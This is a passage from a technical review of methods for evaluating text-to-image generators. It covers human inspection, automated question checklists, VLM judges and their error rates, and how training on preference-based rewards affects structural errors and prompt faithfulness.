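In contrast, the experts on Chinese painting described earlier agreed more on comparisons than on scores. But they were judging taste, while Gecko's raters were checking facts, such as whether the picture had three dogs. Checking whether a hand has five fingers is closer to checking a fact, so itemised questions probably suit structural errors better than side-by-side choices do.

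The ranking of generators depended somewhat on the rating form. By average score, SDXL ranked first on the existing prompts and Muse ranked first on the skill-based ones under all three forms that rate one image at a time, though SDXL's lead over Muse was not statistically significant. Imagen ranked last on the existing prompts under single scores and word-by-word marks, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked last under the questions.

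Wiles and colleagues then removed prompts that raters found hard to judge, such as one for "a futuristic sculpture". All four forms ranked the generators the same way on the remaining skill-based prompts, though some disagreements remained on the others. The forms agreed less on individual pairs of images, where ratings of single images predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time. A developer who wants to rank generators can therefore use almost any of these forms with well-chosen prompts, but the choice of form matters more for training, where each pair affects the result.

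More specific wording can raise agreement between raters even when each gives only one overall judgment. Otani and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 images, half of them real photographs, with two versions of a questionnaire. The vague version asked about general quality and used generic labels. The specific version asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and defined each option. With the specific version, agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on this question and from 0.07 to 0.26 on how well the image matched the text.

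### What inspection costs

RichHF-18K took 27 annotators about 3,000 hours. Three annotators inspected each of the 18,000 images for an average of about 200 seconds apiece, or ten minutes per image in total. In that time, people could cast about 150 ordinary votes at four seconds each. Otani and colleagues paid their crowd workers about $10 an hour, which would put the cost of inspection at about $1.70 per image and $30,000 for the whole dataset. This is cheap for a large developer, but inspecting a million images this way would cost $1.7 million.

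Liang and colleagues saved time by having annotators mark points, which was much faster than drawing boxes, and by leaving out prompts with more than 20 words. Without longer prompts, the data covers only fairly simple requests.

Even after training and calibration, annotators often disagreed about how serious a fault was. In RichHF-18K, all three annotators gave the same score to only about a quarter of the images, though their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%. This is only moderate agreement, because the scale has five points and most scores were near the middle.

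Some cases have no clear answer. Wang and colleagues describe pictures in which an apparent extra hand might belong to someone else. Liang and colleagues found it unclear how to mark an object that is missing from a picture, since it has no location. This may help explain why their model's predictions correlated fairly well with the human maps for implausible regions (0.56) but poorly for regions that didn't match the prompt (0.21).

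Long sessions could also make inspectors careless, although the closest evidence is about inattention rather than tiredness. Otani and colleagues gave the same task to groups of crowd workers with different qualifications. The median time per image ranged from 12 seconds in the fastest group to 25 seconds in the slowest, whose workers had Amazon's "Master" status.

| | Fastest group | Slowest group |
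|---|---|---|
| Realism score for generated images (out of 5) | 3.81 | 2.65 |
| Realism score for real photographs | 4.78 | 4.58 |
| Agreement on realism | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Both groups gave real photographs high scores, but the fast workers scored generated images much higher than the Master workers did. The two groups were different people, so the Master workers' extra seconds may not explain the gap. Still, we would expect this gap if hurried raters overlook faults. Overlooked faults would mislead a model trained on inspection data, because it treats every unmarked region as sound.

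Inspection can also penalise pictures for giving users what they asked for. The instructions for RichHF-18K exempt distortions that the prompt specifies, and those for the Human Artifact Dataset exempt missing and extra body parts on the same basis. If a prompt asks for a three-armed alien, the third arm therefore isn't marked as a flaw. The exemption is less helpful when the oddity comes from a style. A cartoon character may have four fingers on each hand, but the prompt probably won't mention them. Liang and colleagues mostly chose photorealistic images, so their data provides little evidence of how annotators handle such cases.

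A detector trained on the marks may not account for the exemptions. Wang and colleagues' detector mistook Wolverine's claws for an extra hand in a real photograph. They strongly discourage using it on pictures of real people, because it could label someone's health condition or unusual body as a fault. A generator trained on the same labels may also stop drawing amputees in ordinary scenes if every missing limb counts against an image unless the prompt asks for it.

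## What can automated question checklists verify?

Careful inspection takes people minutes per image, so researchers have tried to automate it with checklists, in which one AI model writes specific questions about a picture and another answers them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, introduced the method that most later checklists build on. For the prompt "a woman playing a guitar by a window", it works like this:

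1. A language model (originally GPT-3) picks out the elements of the prompt, such as the woman, the guitar, the playing and the window.
2. It writes two questions about each element. One should get the answer yes, such as "Is there a guitar?" The other has the element as its answer, such as "What is the woman playing?", with a list of options.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. If the two models disagree about a question, the method drops it.
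4. A VLM judge answers the remaining questions by looking at the picture.
5. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones:

score = (1/N) Σ 1[judge's answer to question i = expected answer]

N is the number of questions, and the term in brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A picture that matches on nine out of ten questions scores 90%, and the developer can see which question it failed.

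The glossy guitar picture can score 100% on this checklist. It contains everything in the prompt, and no question covers how many fingers the woman has or whether the strings are taut. The questions all come from the prompt, so the score, like CLIPScore, measures only prompt faithfulness.

TIFA was clearly better than CLIPScore at measuring faithfulness. Hu and colleagues had people rate how well 800 images matched their prompts, and TIFA's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. However, *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* criticises tests of this kind for using images that are easy to tell apart. The five generators in the TIFA test ranged from minDALL-E to Stable Diffusion 2.1, so some of the differences between their images were probably large.

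### When one answer depends on another

TIFA's score treats every question as independent, which can give a picture credit for details of an object that isn't there. The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), which Cho, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, fixes this with a graph that records which questions depend on which. It breaks the prompt into small units of meaning and turns each into a yes/no question. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as failed.

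Suppose the prompt is "a woman playing a red guitar by a window", and the generator draws a woman in a red dress sitting by a window, with no guitar.

| Question | Depends on | Judge's answer | Flat list | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a woman? | – | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a guitar? | – | No | 0 | 0 |
| Is the guitar red? | Guitar | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is the woman playing the guitar? | Woman, guitar | No | 0 | 0 |
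| Is there a window? | – | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is the woman by the window? | Woman, window | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **67%** | **50%** |

The judge has answered the third question from the colour of the dress, so the flat list gives the picture a point for a red guitar that doesn't exist. TIFA's multiple-choice questions make this mistake more likely, because a judge that has to pick the guitar's colour from a list can't answer that there is no guitar. Hu and colleagues gave people who answered the same questions a "None of the above" option. They also told the people rating faithfulness to count a missing object's attributes as lost, a dependency rule that the TIFA score lacked.

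Researchers still use this kind of scoring. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports dependency-gated scores from two judges. But dependencies only affect a score when the picture is missing something in the prompt. Both guitar pictures contain a guitar, so dependencies would not change either score.

### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore, from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), replaces the list with a single question. It asks a VLM whether the image shows the full prompt, to be answered in one word, and uses the probability that the model assigns to "yes":

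VQAScore = P("yes" | image, "Does this image show [prompt]?")

VQAScore rates an image by the probability a model gives to the answer "yes". If that probability is 0.8, the image scores 0.8, so a developer can rank several images that would all get a "yes". In *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024), researchers generated three to nine candidate images and ranked them by VQAScore. This improved human ratings two to three times as much as ranking them by PickScore or ImageReward.

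The single question keeps the prompt's context together, but the score doesn't show what went wrong. The score is also a kind of overall rating by a machine, although the question is about faithfulness to the prompt, not which picture is nicer.

GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt introduced in 2023, checks images with an object detector instead of asking a model questions. The detector finds and outlines the objects, and a program counts them and works out their relative positions from the coordinates of their bounding boxes. CLIP identifies their colours. This method is easy to audit but inflexible. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table may fail because the two boxes overlap too much. The detector also recognises only the 80 kinds of object in its training data, which don't include guitars.

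### Judges fall behind the generators

When GenEval came out, it matched human judgments on 83% of images. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether it was still this accurate by collecting more than 23,000 human annotations of images from eight generators. The table shows four of the generators.

| Generator | GenEval score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
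| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The error grew from about 2 points for the oldest generator to 17.7 for the newest. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector and CLIP stayed the same while generated images changed, and both models increasingly rejected correct images. A developer relying on GenEval would have thought Qwen-Image was 6 points better than Gemini, although people found the two about equal.

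GenEval 2 uses harder prompts, each with three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. Templates generate both the prompts and one question per atom, so the questions cover every part of the prompt. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, averages the probability that the judge gives to each correct answer, combining TIFA's list of questions with VQAScore's use of probabilities.

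The average has two versions. Suppose the judge gives the correct answers to three questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.63, which roughly reflects how much of the prompt the image matches. The geometric mean (the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) is 0.43, because one failure lowers it more, and it is meant to reflect whether the image matches the whole prompt.

In a comparison with human judgments, the geometric version ranked a fully correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Its absolute scores are less reliable. It scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 44.6%, but people judged only 31.0% of the model's images fully correct. The gap is probably partly because a geometric mean still gives some credit to images that fail on one atom.

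VLM judges also become less reliable as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen as the judge for VQAScore. Each version's judgments matched people's well on images from generators older than itself, but less well on images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, perhaps because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar images.

### Questions whose correct answer is no

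DSG and Soft-TIFA assume that the correct answer to every question is yes. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption works badly for prompts that exclude something. If the prompt is "a guitar with no strings", a checklist may include the question "Does the guitar have strings?" The answer for a correct picture is no, so the picture loses the point.

DEPICT has the judge answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and rewards agreement:

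score for one question = P(yes from image) × P(yes from prompt) + P(no from image) × P(no from prompt)

Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 from the image and 0.05 from the prompt, with the remaining probability in each case going to "no". The old method scores the image 0.1, while DEPICT scores it 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86.

Ramos and colleagues tested both rules on a task where the metric has to pick the right caption for a photograph from four, many of which say that something is absent. Assuming yes gave 19% accuracy, worse than the 25% expected from guessing, while the agreement rule gave 88%. VQAScore already reached 85%, because its single question includes the word "no" or "without". They also found that DSG's method of splitting captions into units produced no units, and therefore no questions, for 47% of the negated captions.

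The final DEPICT score is the average of this checklist score and VQAScore. The table shows how well four methods, all using the same judge model, correlate with human ratings of prompt match in three datasets.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

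One overall question beat both older checklists on two of the three datasets. This seems to conflict with the GenEval 2 results, but those used prompts that divide neatly into atoms, and this comparison uses the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA. DEPICT's lead over the next best method is statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. So asking many questions doesn't necessarily make a score more accurate, even for prompt faithfulness. The stronger argument for a checklist is that it shows which part of the prompt failed.

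### How often is the judge wrong?

A checklist also depends on the judge answering individual questions correctly. In 2023, the best judge tested in *TIFA* agreed with people on 84.5% of questions. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on harder questions, including ones about actions, comparisons and grammar. Five people checked 1,200 requirements on images from ten generators, and the judges' answers were compared with the majority answer.

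| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One person, compared with the other four | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% |

These figures overstate how well the judges find faults. People decided that the images met about 83% of the requirements, so a judge that always answered yes would agree with them about 83% of the time, which is more often than Qwen did.

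People found about 208 failures among the 1,200 checks. Gemini marked 73 of these as passes, so it missed about 35% of the failures, while GPT-5.6 missed about 33%. Gemini also rejected 95 requirements that people thought the images had met, so about four in ten of its rejections were wrong.

Gemini's answers matched people's most often on questions about style (90%) and least often on questions about logical reasoning (80%). Over half of the mismatches involved either combinations of conditions or spatial relations and actions, and another 21% involved borderline visual evidence. People also disagreed with one another more on the types of question where Gemini's answers matched theirs less often.

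Despite these errors, Gemini's ranking of the ten generators correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking, and even Qwen's reached 0.90. With 120 checks per generator, many mistakes cancel out, as they do in rankings based on quick human ratings.

A judge can do much better if it has to show its evidence. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) describes a benchmark of 801 very hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The judge first answers easy questions, such as whether there are many dice, and an image that fails any of these scores zero. For the hard questions, the judge marks the relevant parts of the image, for example by drawing a box around each die, and checks that each mark is in the right place. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. If a compass needle should point at the sun, the judge extends a line from the needle, and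 the program tests whether the line crosses the sun.

On 117 hard questions, this raised the judge's agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%. It takes about 60 calls to the judge per image, which is practical for a benchmark but requires a lot of computation for training on millions of images.

When the judge can't find an object after several attempts, GenOlympiad drops the task instead of marking it as failed. Tasks were dropped more often for images from weaker generators. Some objects were small or hidden, but others may have been too malformed to recognise, so dropping these tasks could remove some of the worst structural errors from the results.

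The highest GenOlympiad scores came from language models that drew by writing code, but higher scores did not always mean more attractive pictures. GPT-6 Astra satisfied every requirement in 40.5% of tasks, compared with 23.9% for the best image generator, Nano Banana Pro. However, an automatic judge of aesthetics gave Astra's pictures 4.61 out of 10 and Nano Banana Pro's 5.08. Across models, higher GenOlympiad scores correlated strongly with higher rankings in public preference votes, although Nano Banana Pro ranked only in the middle on the voting sites.

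### An object can be present in the wrong way

Even when the judge answers every question correctly, a picture with a perfect score may not be what the user meant. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the example "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up." The user wants a dragon-shaped island, but a generator may draw an island and a dragon. A checklist with the question "Is there a dragon?" will reward this mistake and may penalise a correct picture, which has no actual dragon in it.

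Ma, Yang and Chen collected 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. They wrote four questions for each: whether the main subject is still there, whether the thing it is compared to stays out of the scene, whether the scene makes sense, and whether the picture conveys the intended meaning. They tested five generators on 193 of the prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On the second question, 58% of the images scored 0 or 1 out of 3, while more than 70% got full marks on each of the other three.

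The researchers then scored 200 of the images with a TIFA-style checklist, and 84% of those images got a perfect score. The correlation between these scores and the scores from the four questions was −0.04, but this is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated, because the checklist scores vary so little. The number of perfect scores is better evidence that the checklist misses the problem.

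The unwanted dragon is a failure of faithfulness, not of structure, since it may be well drawn. A checklist could catch it by asking whether the dragon is a separate creature, with "no" as the expected answer. To write that question, the language model has to identify the dragon as part of a comparison, not just list the nouns.

### Which checklists ask about structure?

Most benchmarks of this kind deliberately leave structure out. Hu and colleagues told their raters to focus on faithfulness instead of image quality. In their audit of GenEval, Kamath and colleagues asked every annotator whether the objects were well-formed, but only to help them keep quality separate from prompt match, and they left the answers out of the analysis. RichHF-18K includes human scores for both plausibility and prompt match, but Ramos and colleagues tested DEPICT only on the prompt-match scores. These choices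 are reasonable for measuring faithfulness, but they mean that good agreement with human ratings in these studies is no reason to trust a checklist on structure.

Severe structural errors can still lower a score. A guitar so deformed that the judge can't recognise it will fail "Is there a guitar?" The slack strings and the sixth finger are too minor to affect the score, so a developer who used the checklist as a training signal would reward the glossy picture and the one with a playable guitar equally.

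The obvious solution is to add questions such as "Does each hand have five fingers?" and "Do the strings run from the bridge to the headstock?" This is simple with TIFA or Soft-TIFA, but may not work with DEPICT. DEPICT weights each question by the difference between the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no" when given only the prompt. If the prompt doesn't settle the answer, the weight is close to zero. The prompt about the woman by the window doesn't mention fingers, so that question might get little weight, although the weight could still be high if the judge gives "yes" a high probability because hands usually have five fingers.

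A few benchmarks check more than the prompt's literal contents. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds questions about image quality and tests whether generators follow scientific laws that the prompt only implies. One prompt describes a rubber duck and a solid steel ball in a large tank of still water. The duck should float and the ball should sink, so this checklist can catch a floating ball as a structural error.

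The prompt had to be very precise for this to work. An earlier version asked for "A rubber duck and a metal ball in a water tank". A generator could draw a tiny tank with the ball resting on top of the duck, which would match the prompt and keep the duck under water without breaking any physical law. The final version states the tank's size, puts the objects in separate places and specifies that everything has come to rest. Questions about the structure of ordinary pictures have the same difficulty. For example, slack strings are wrong on a guitar someone is playing but normal on one someone is restringing.

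Sun and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 160 images for the scientific prompts. The correlation was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but 0.51 with a weaker open model answering the same questions. These correlations are for total scores, so they don't show how often either judge detects a particular fault.

GenOlympiad also has a category for physical consistency, with requirements such as water jets from different heights landing in different places. The best image generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro, fully satisfied only 13.8% of these prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied 8.1%, but this rose to 25.0% when a language model rewrote the prompts in more detail. Some of its errors therefore came from failing to infer what should happen, rather than from being unable to draw it. As in T2I-ReasonBench, the physics questions cover only what the prompt sets up.

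*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a checklist for structure. Its comparison of earlier methods shows that most prompt-based checklists don't assess image quality. DynEval uses one set of questions about the prompt and another about the picture itself. For the second set, it lists the objects in the picture and their relationships, then generates questions about the realism and structure of each one. These questions could therefore cover the guitar strings, or a hand not mentioned in the prompt.

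DynEval's evaluators are small models trained on 250,000 examples labelled by a much larger VLM, without any human ratings. Marjit and colleagues report that, across 11 benchmarks, they agree with people better overall than existing evaluators do. But the small models learned both what to ask and how to answer from the larger one, so they will probably miss many of the same structural errors.

It is hard to know how many that would be. TIFA, GenEval 2, UniGenBench++ and DEPICT compare judges with people on whether pictures match their prompts, but give no error rate for extra fingers or unplayable guitars. The closest evidence comes from VisionReward in 2024, whose trained judge did worse than guessing on two questions about hands. Current models are much more capable, but GPT-5.6 still missed a third of the failures in UniGenBench++ when the question specified exactly what to look for. A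 slack string is a smaller detail than most of the requirements in those questions.

The GenOlympiad results suggest that marking the evidence on the image might help judges check hands and guitars. Marking helped a great deal with counting dice and extending a line from a compass needle, which are similar to counting fingers and following a guitar string from the bridge to the headstock. The checklist would still have to include questions about these details.

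## Does training on preference votes favour looking right over being right?

Few checklists cover structure, so a developer who wants playable guitars often has to rely on preference votes to penalise slack strings. How well this works depends partly on how many raters notice them. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the relationship.

Suppose the glossy guitar picture's style gives it a lead of 1 point over the plain one in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the slack strings cost it 3 points with every rater who notices them. Someone who misses the strings picks the glossy picture 73% of the time. For someone who notices them, the lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 2, and the figure drops to 12%. If a share q of raters notices, then

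P(glossy picture wins) = (1 − q) × 0.73 + q × 0.12

| Raters who notice | Votes for the glossy picture | Lead that fits the votes | Implied cost of the strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 61% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 38% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 24% | −1.14 | 2.14 |
| 100% | 12% | −2.00 | 3.00 |

The broken guitar wins the vote unless at least about 38% of raters notice its slack strings. If 20% notice, a reward model that fits the votes perfectly will deduct 0.56 points for the slack strings, less than a fifth of what a rater who sees them would deduct.

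Collecting more votes removes noise but doesn't help when most raters miss a defect. If 20% of raters notice the defect, a majority of 19 voters will still choose the glossy picture about 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 99% of the time. Filtering for agreement, as Ma and colleagues did for HPSv3, doesn't help either. Votes split most evenly on defects that around 38% of raters notice, so the filter would drop those pairs first, although a reward model could learn from them about defects that are moderately hard to notice.

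In the same model, if the two pictures are equally stylish and 20% of raters notice the slack strings, the playable guitar wins 59% of votes, so training on such pairs should still make slack strings rarer. Votes do harm mainly when a generator can gain style by giving up structure, or when the more stylish pictures happen to contain more defects.

### How existing scores treat known defects

Hong and colleagues tested whether scores used in training penalise structural errors. They collected 202 pairs of generated images in which people had judged one image clean and the other to contain artifacts. Both images in a pair were generated for the same prompt. A score received 1 point for rating the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating the defective image higher.

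| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

HPS v2's result is what we would expect from guessing, which would usually get between 87 and 115 pairs right. The Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive an image is, did worse than guessing, perhaps because the defective images in this set were more colourful or had more in them.

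Grounding DINO is an object detector, and ORM is a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. Their main weakness is that each gave the two images the same score in most pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four.

ImageReward did best and was also the reward model least biased towards attractive faces. Its more careful annotation may explain both results, but its different network could also explain them.

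Hong and colleagues chose these pairs to test for artifacts, so the accuracies may be different on a generator's ordinary output.

### Distortions appeared under every reward

Hong and colleagues then used some of these scores to train Janus-Pro, an open image generator with 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. They ran reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

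The runs mostly improved the kind of score they trained on and lowered others. The HPS run raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for composition and prompt match. The Grounding DINO and ORM runs did the reverse. Training on HPS also produced pictures with vivid, oversaturated colours, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. On the 1-billion version, the HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

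Structural distortions appeared in all four runs. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Neither Grounding DINO nor ORM is meant to measure beauty, so a preference for glossy pictures can't be the whole explanation. A generator will keep making distorted rackets under any reward that doesn't penalise them.

These examples don't show that training caused the distortions. Hong and colleagues report no count of them before and after training, and Janus-Pro may have produced just as many before it. None of the four rewards meaningfully raised the team's own score for freedom from artifacts, which suggests that training didn't remove the distortions but doesn't show whether it added more.

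That score, ArtifactReward, comes from asking a vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts:

ArtifactReward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the image scores 0.75. Hong and colleagues started with a one-line question and refined its wording automatically, using about 200 labelled images and without retraining the model. In each round, a program collected images the model had misjudged, generated criticisms of the question, used them to write new versions, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. The final question lists faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

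ArtifactReward rated the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, for an accuracy of 80%. That figure may be too high if some of the images used to refine the question also appear in the test pairs.

### HPS made a small generator more realistic and a large one less so

Training the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPS alone made its images more realistic, which suggests that preference training doesn't simply trade realism for looks. The table gives realism scores from WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge. "AR" means that Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the reward. T2I-R1 is an existing training method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a question-answering model.

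| Reward | 1 billion | 1 billion + AR | 7 billion | 7 billion + AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Training on HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452 on the small version but lowered it from 0.547 to 0.475 on the large one. The score on a second benchmark, which measures clarity, authenticity and aesthetics together, also rose on the small version, from 0.406 to 0.424, and fell slightly on the large one, from 0.439 to 0.436.

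The noticing model may explain this. A weak generator makes many gross errors that most raters notice, so training on a score built from votes can improve it. A stronger generator's remaining errors are subtler, so fixing them does little to raise the score. But this is a guess based on two versions of one generator. Results also differed on a third benchmark, EvalAlign, whose faithfulness score (how well an image matches reality) fell slightly for both versions after HPS training.

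Oversaturated colours can also make an image look less real even if its structure, such as the hands, is correct, so the drop in realism on the large version may be partly due to colour.

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every run on both versions but made the images somewhat less beautiful. In the HPS runs, aesthetic scores fell from 0.612 to 0.547 on the small version and from 0.653 to 0.582 on the large one, though both remained above the original generators' scores. The evidence for the gain in realism comes from AI judges, which may share some of ArtifactReward's weaknesses, so a human comparison of the final images would be more convincing.

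### Do the most popular generators follow prompts best?

A related study, *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), tests whether generators that win public votes also do what users ask. Its benchmark is built from 310 prompts that users had submitted to a public voting site, and it measures prompt faithfulness rather than structure. The team, from UCLA and Arena Intelligence, includes Hong and one of his co-authors, so the study isn't fully independent of Hong's.

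The prompts average about 430 words, and each comes with around 30 yes/no questions. Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions and Gemini 3 Flash answers them. Ban and colleagues chose long prompts because the best generators already get nearly full marks on older checklists. One prompt asks for a portrait of a woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specific wording and a silver cross in her left ear, among dozens of other details.

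Ban and colleagues checked the judge against a person's answers to 1,810 questions about 100 images. The judge was right 93% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" would have been right about 70% of the time.

| Generator | Checklist score | Place on the voting site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 |
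| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 14 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 |
| Ideogram v3 | 0.523 | 42 |

Ban and colleagues' claim that high rankings on the voting site "fail to predict faithfulness" is too strong for the data in their table. The rank correlation between voting-site ranking and faithfulness is about 0.65, a moderate positive relationship. With only 11 generators, the true correlation could be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.9. Recraft V4 and HunyuanImage 3.0 cause most of the mismatch, and without them the correlation would be nearly 0.9. Elsewhere, they call the ranking a weak proxy for faithfulness, which fits the data better.

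The mismatch may also come from prompt length rather than taste. Rankings on the voting site depend on votes across all kinds of prompts, many of them short, while the benchmark uses some of the longest. Recraft V4 may handle long prompts unusually well. To find out whether voters overlook missing details, researchers would need votes on the benchmark's 310 prompts.

The ranking of the generators doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote a new set, every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place.

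### Training on HPSv3 lowered faithfulness on one generator and raised it on another

Ban and colleagues also tested these scores as training rewards. They used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on PickScore, HPSv3 and a checklist that uses the dependency rules described earlier. They took about 10,000 prompts from the voting site and generated 24 images per prompt.

After 1,000 steps of training on HPSv3 alone, the HPSv3 score rose by 33% on new prompts, while prompt faithfulness fell by about 14%. HPSv3's raters were supposed to consider the match with the prompt, but the generator learned to raise the score while leaving out more of what users asked for. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% but didn't improve PickScore or HPSv3.

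The 14% drop is not typical of a wider set of runs. The table gives scores on Arena-T2I Hard for two generators after training on different rewards. The four-reward mix combines PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
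| Four-reward mix | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore + checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Training without the checklist raised faithfulness in five of the eight runs, though some of the changes were very small. Of the four rewards, HPSv3 had the worst effect on Stable Diffusion but the best on FLUX. So training on preference scores can reduce faithfulness, but not reliably, and the result depends on the generator as well as the reward.

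Adding the checklist to PickScore gave the highest faithfulness on both generators. In a FLUX run of 1,250 steps, the combination raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5% on new prompts, so the two goals don't have to conflict. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%, while training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%.

Preference and checklist scores are hard to combine because they have different scales. Suppose one image gets 10 for preference and 0.5 on the checklist, and another gets 6 and 0.9. Adding the scores gives 10.5 and 6.9, so the checklist hardly affects the total. Ban and colleagues use GDPO, which converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the group's mean before adding them. The preference scores become +1 and −1 and the checklist scores become −1 and +1, so each image totals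 0.

GDPO itself probably contributed little to the improvement. An AI judge preferred its images to those from a plain weighted sum only 51.3% of the time. On faithfulness alone, the plain sum won 57.2% of comparisons, though this figure comes from a keyword search of the judge's comments that left a third or more of them unclassified. Most of the improvement seems to come from including a checklist in the reward. The dependency rules also helped, since a version without them won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full method.

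### Where a defect can get lost

A generator trained on votes can produce structural errors for at least three reasons. Each involves a different step between the picture and the training signal, so each needs a different test.

| Cause | What goes wrong | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' blind spots | People vote for the defective image because they miss the fault | Vary viewing time or the question while keeping the images the same |
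| The reward model's weak vision | People reject the defective image, but the score doesn't reflect this | Compare people and the reward model on the same pairs |
| Over-optimization | The score works on ordinary images but fails on the ones training produces | Collect new votes as training proceeds |

The 202 pairs aren't enough to tell which of the first two causes is responsible. HPS v2 may be at chance because it can't detect the artifacts, or because its raters often voted for images with such artifacts. Asking ordinary raters to vote quickly on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If they chose the clean image 80% of the time, HPS v2 would be mostly at fault, but if they chose it 53% of the time, HPS v2 would be accurately reproducing their votes.

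The clearest evidence on over-optimization comes from a human study that Ban and colleagues ran to check their AI judge. In 1,899 votes, people compared images from the Stable Diffusion version trained on both PickScore and the checklist with images from six alternatives, without seeing the AI judge's verdicts.

| Alternative | Votes for PickScore + checklist |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 55.9% |
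| Trained on PickScore | 56.2% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 63.0% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on its own best images | 64.9% |
| Trained on the four-reward mix | 70.2% |
| Trained on ImageReward | 95.5% |

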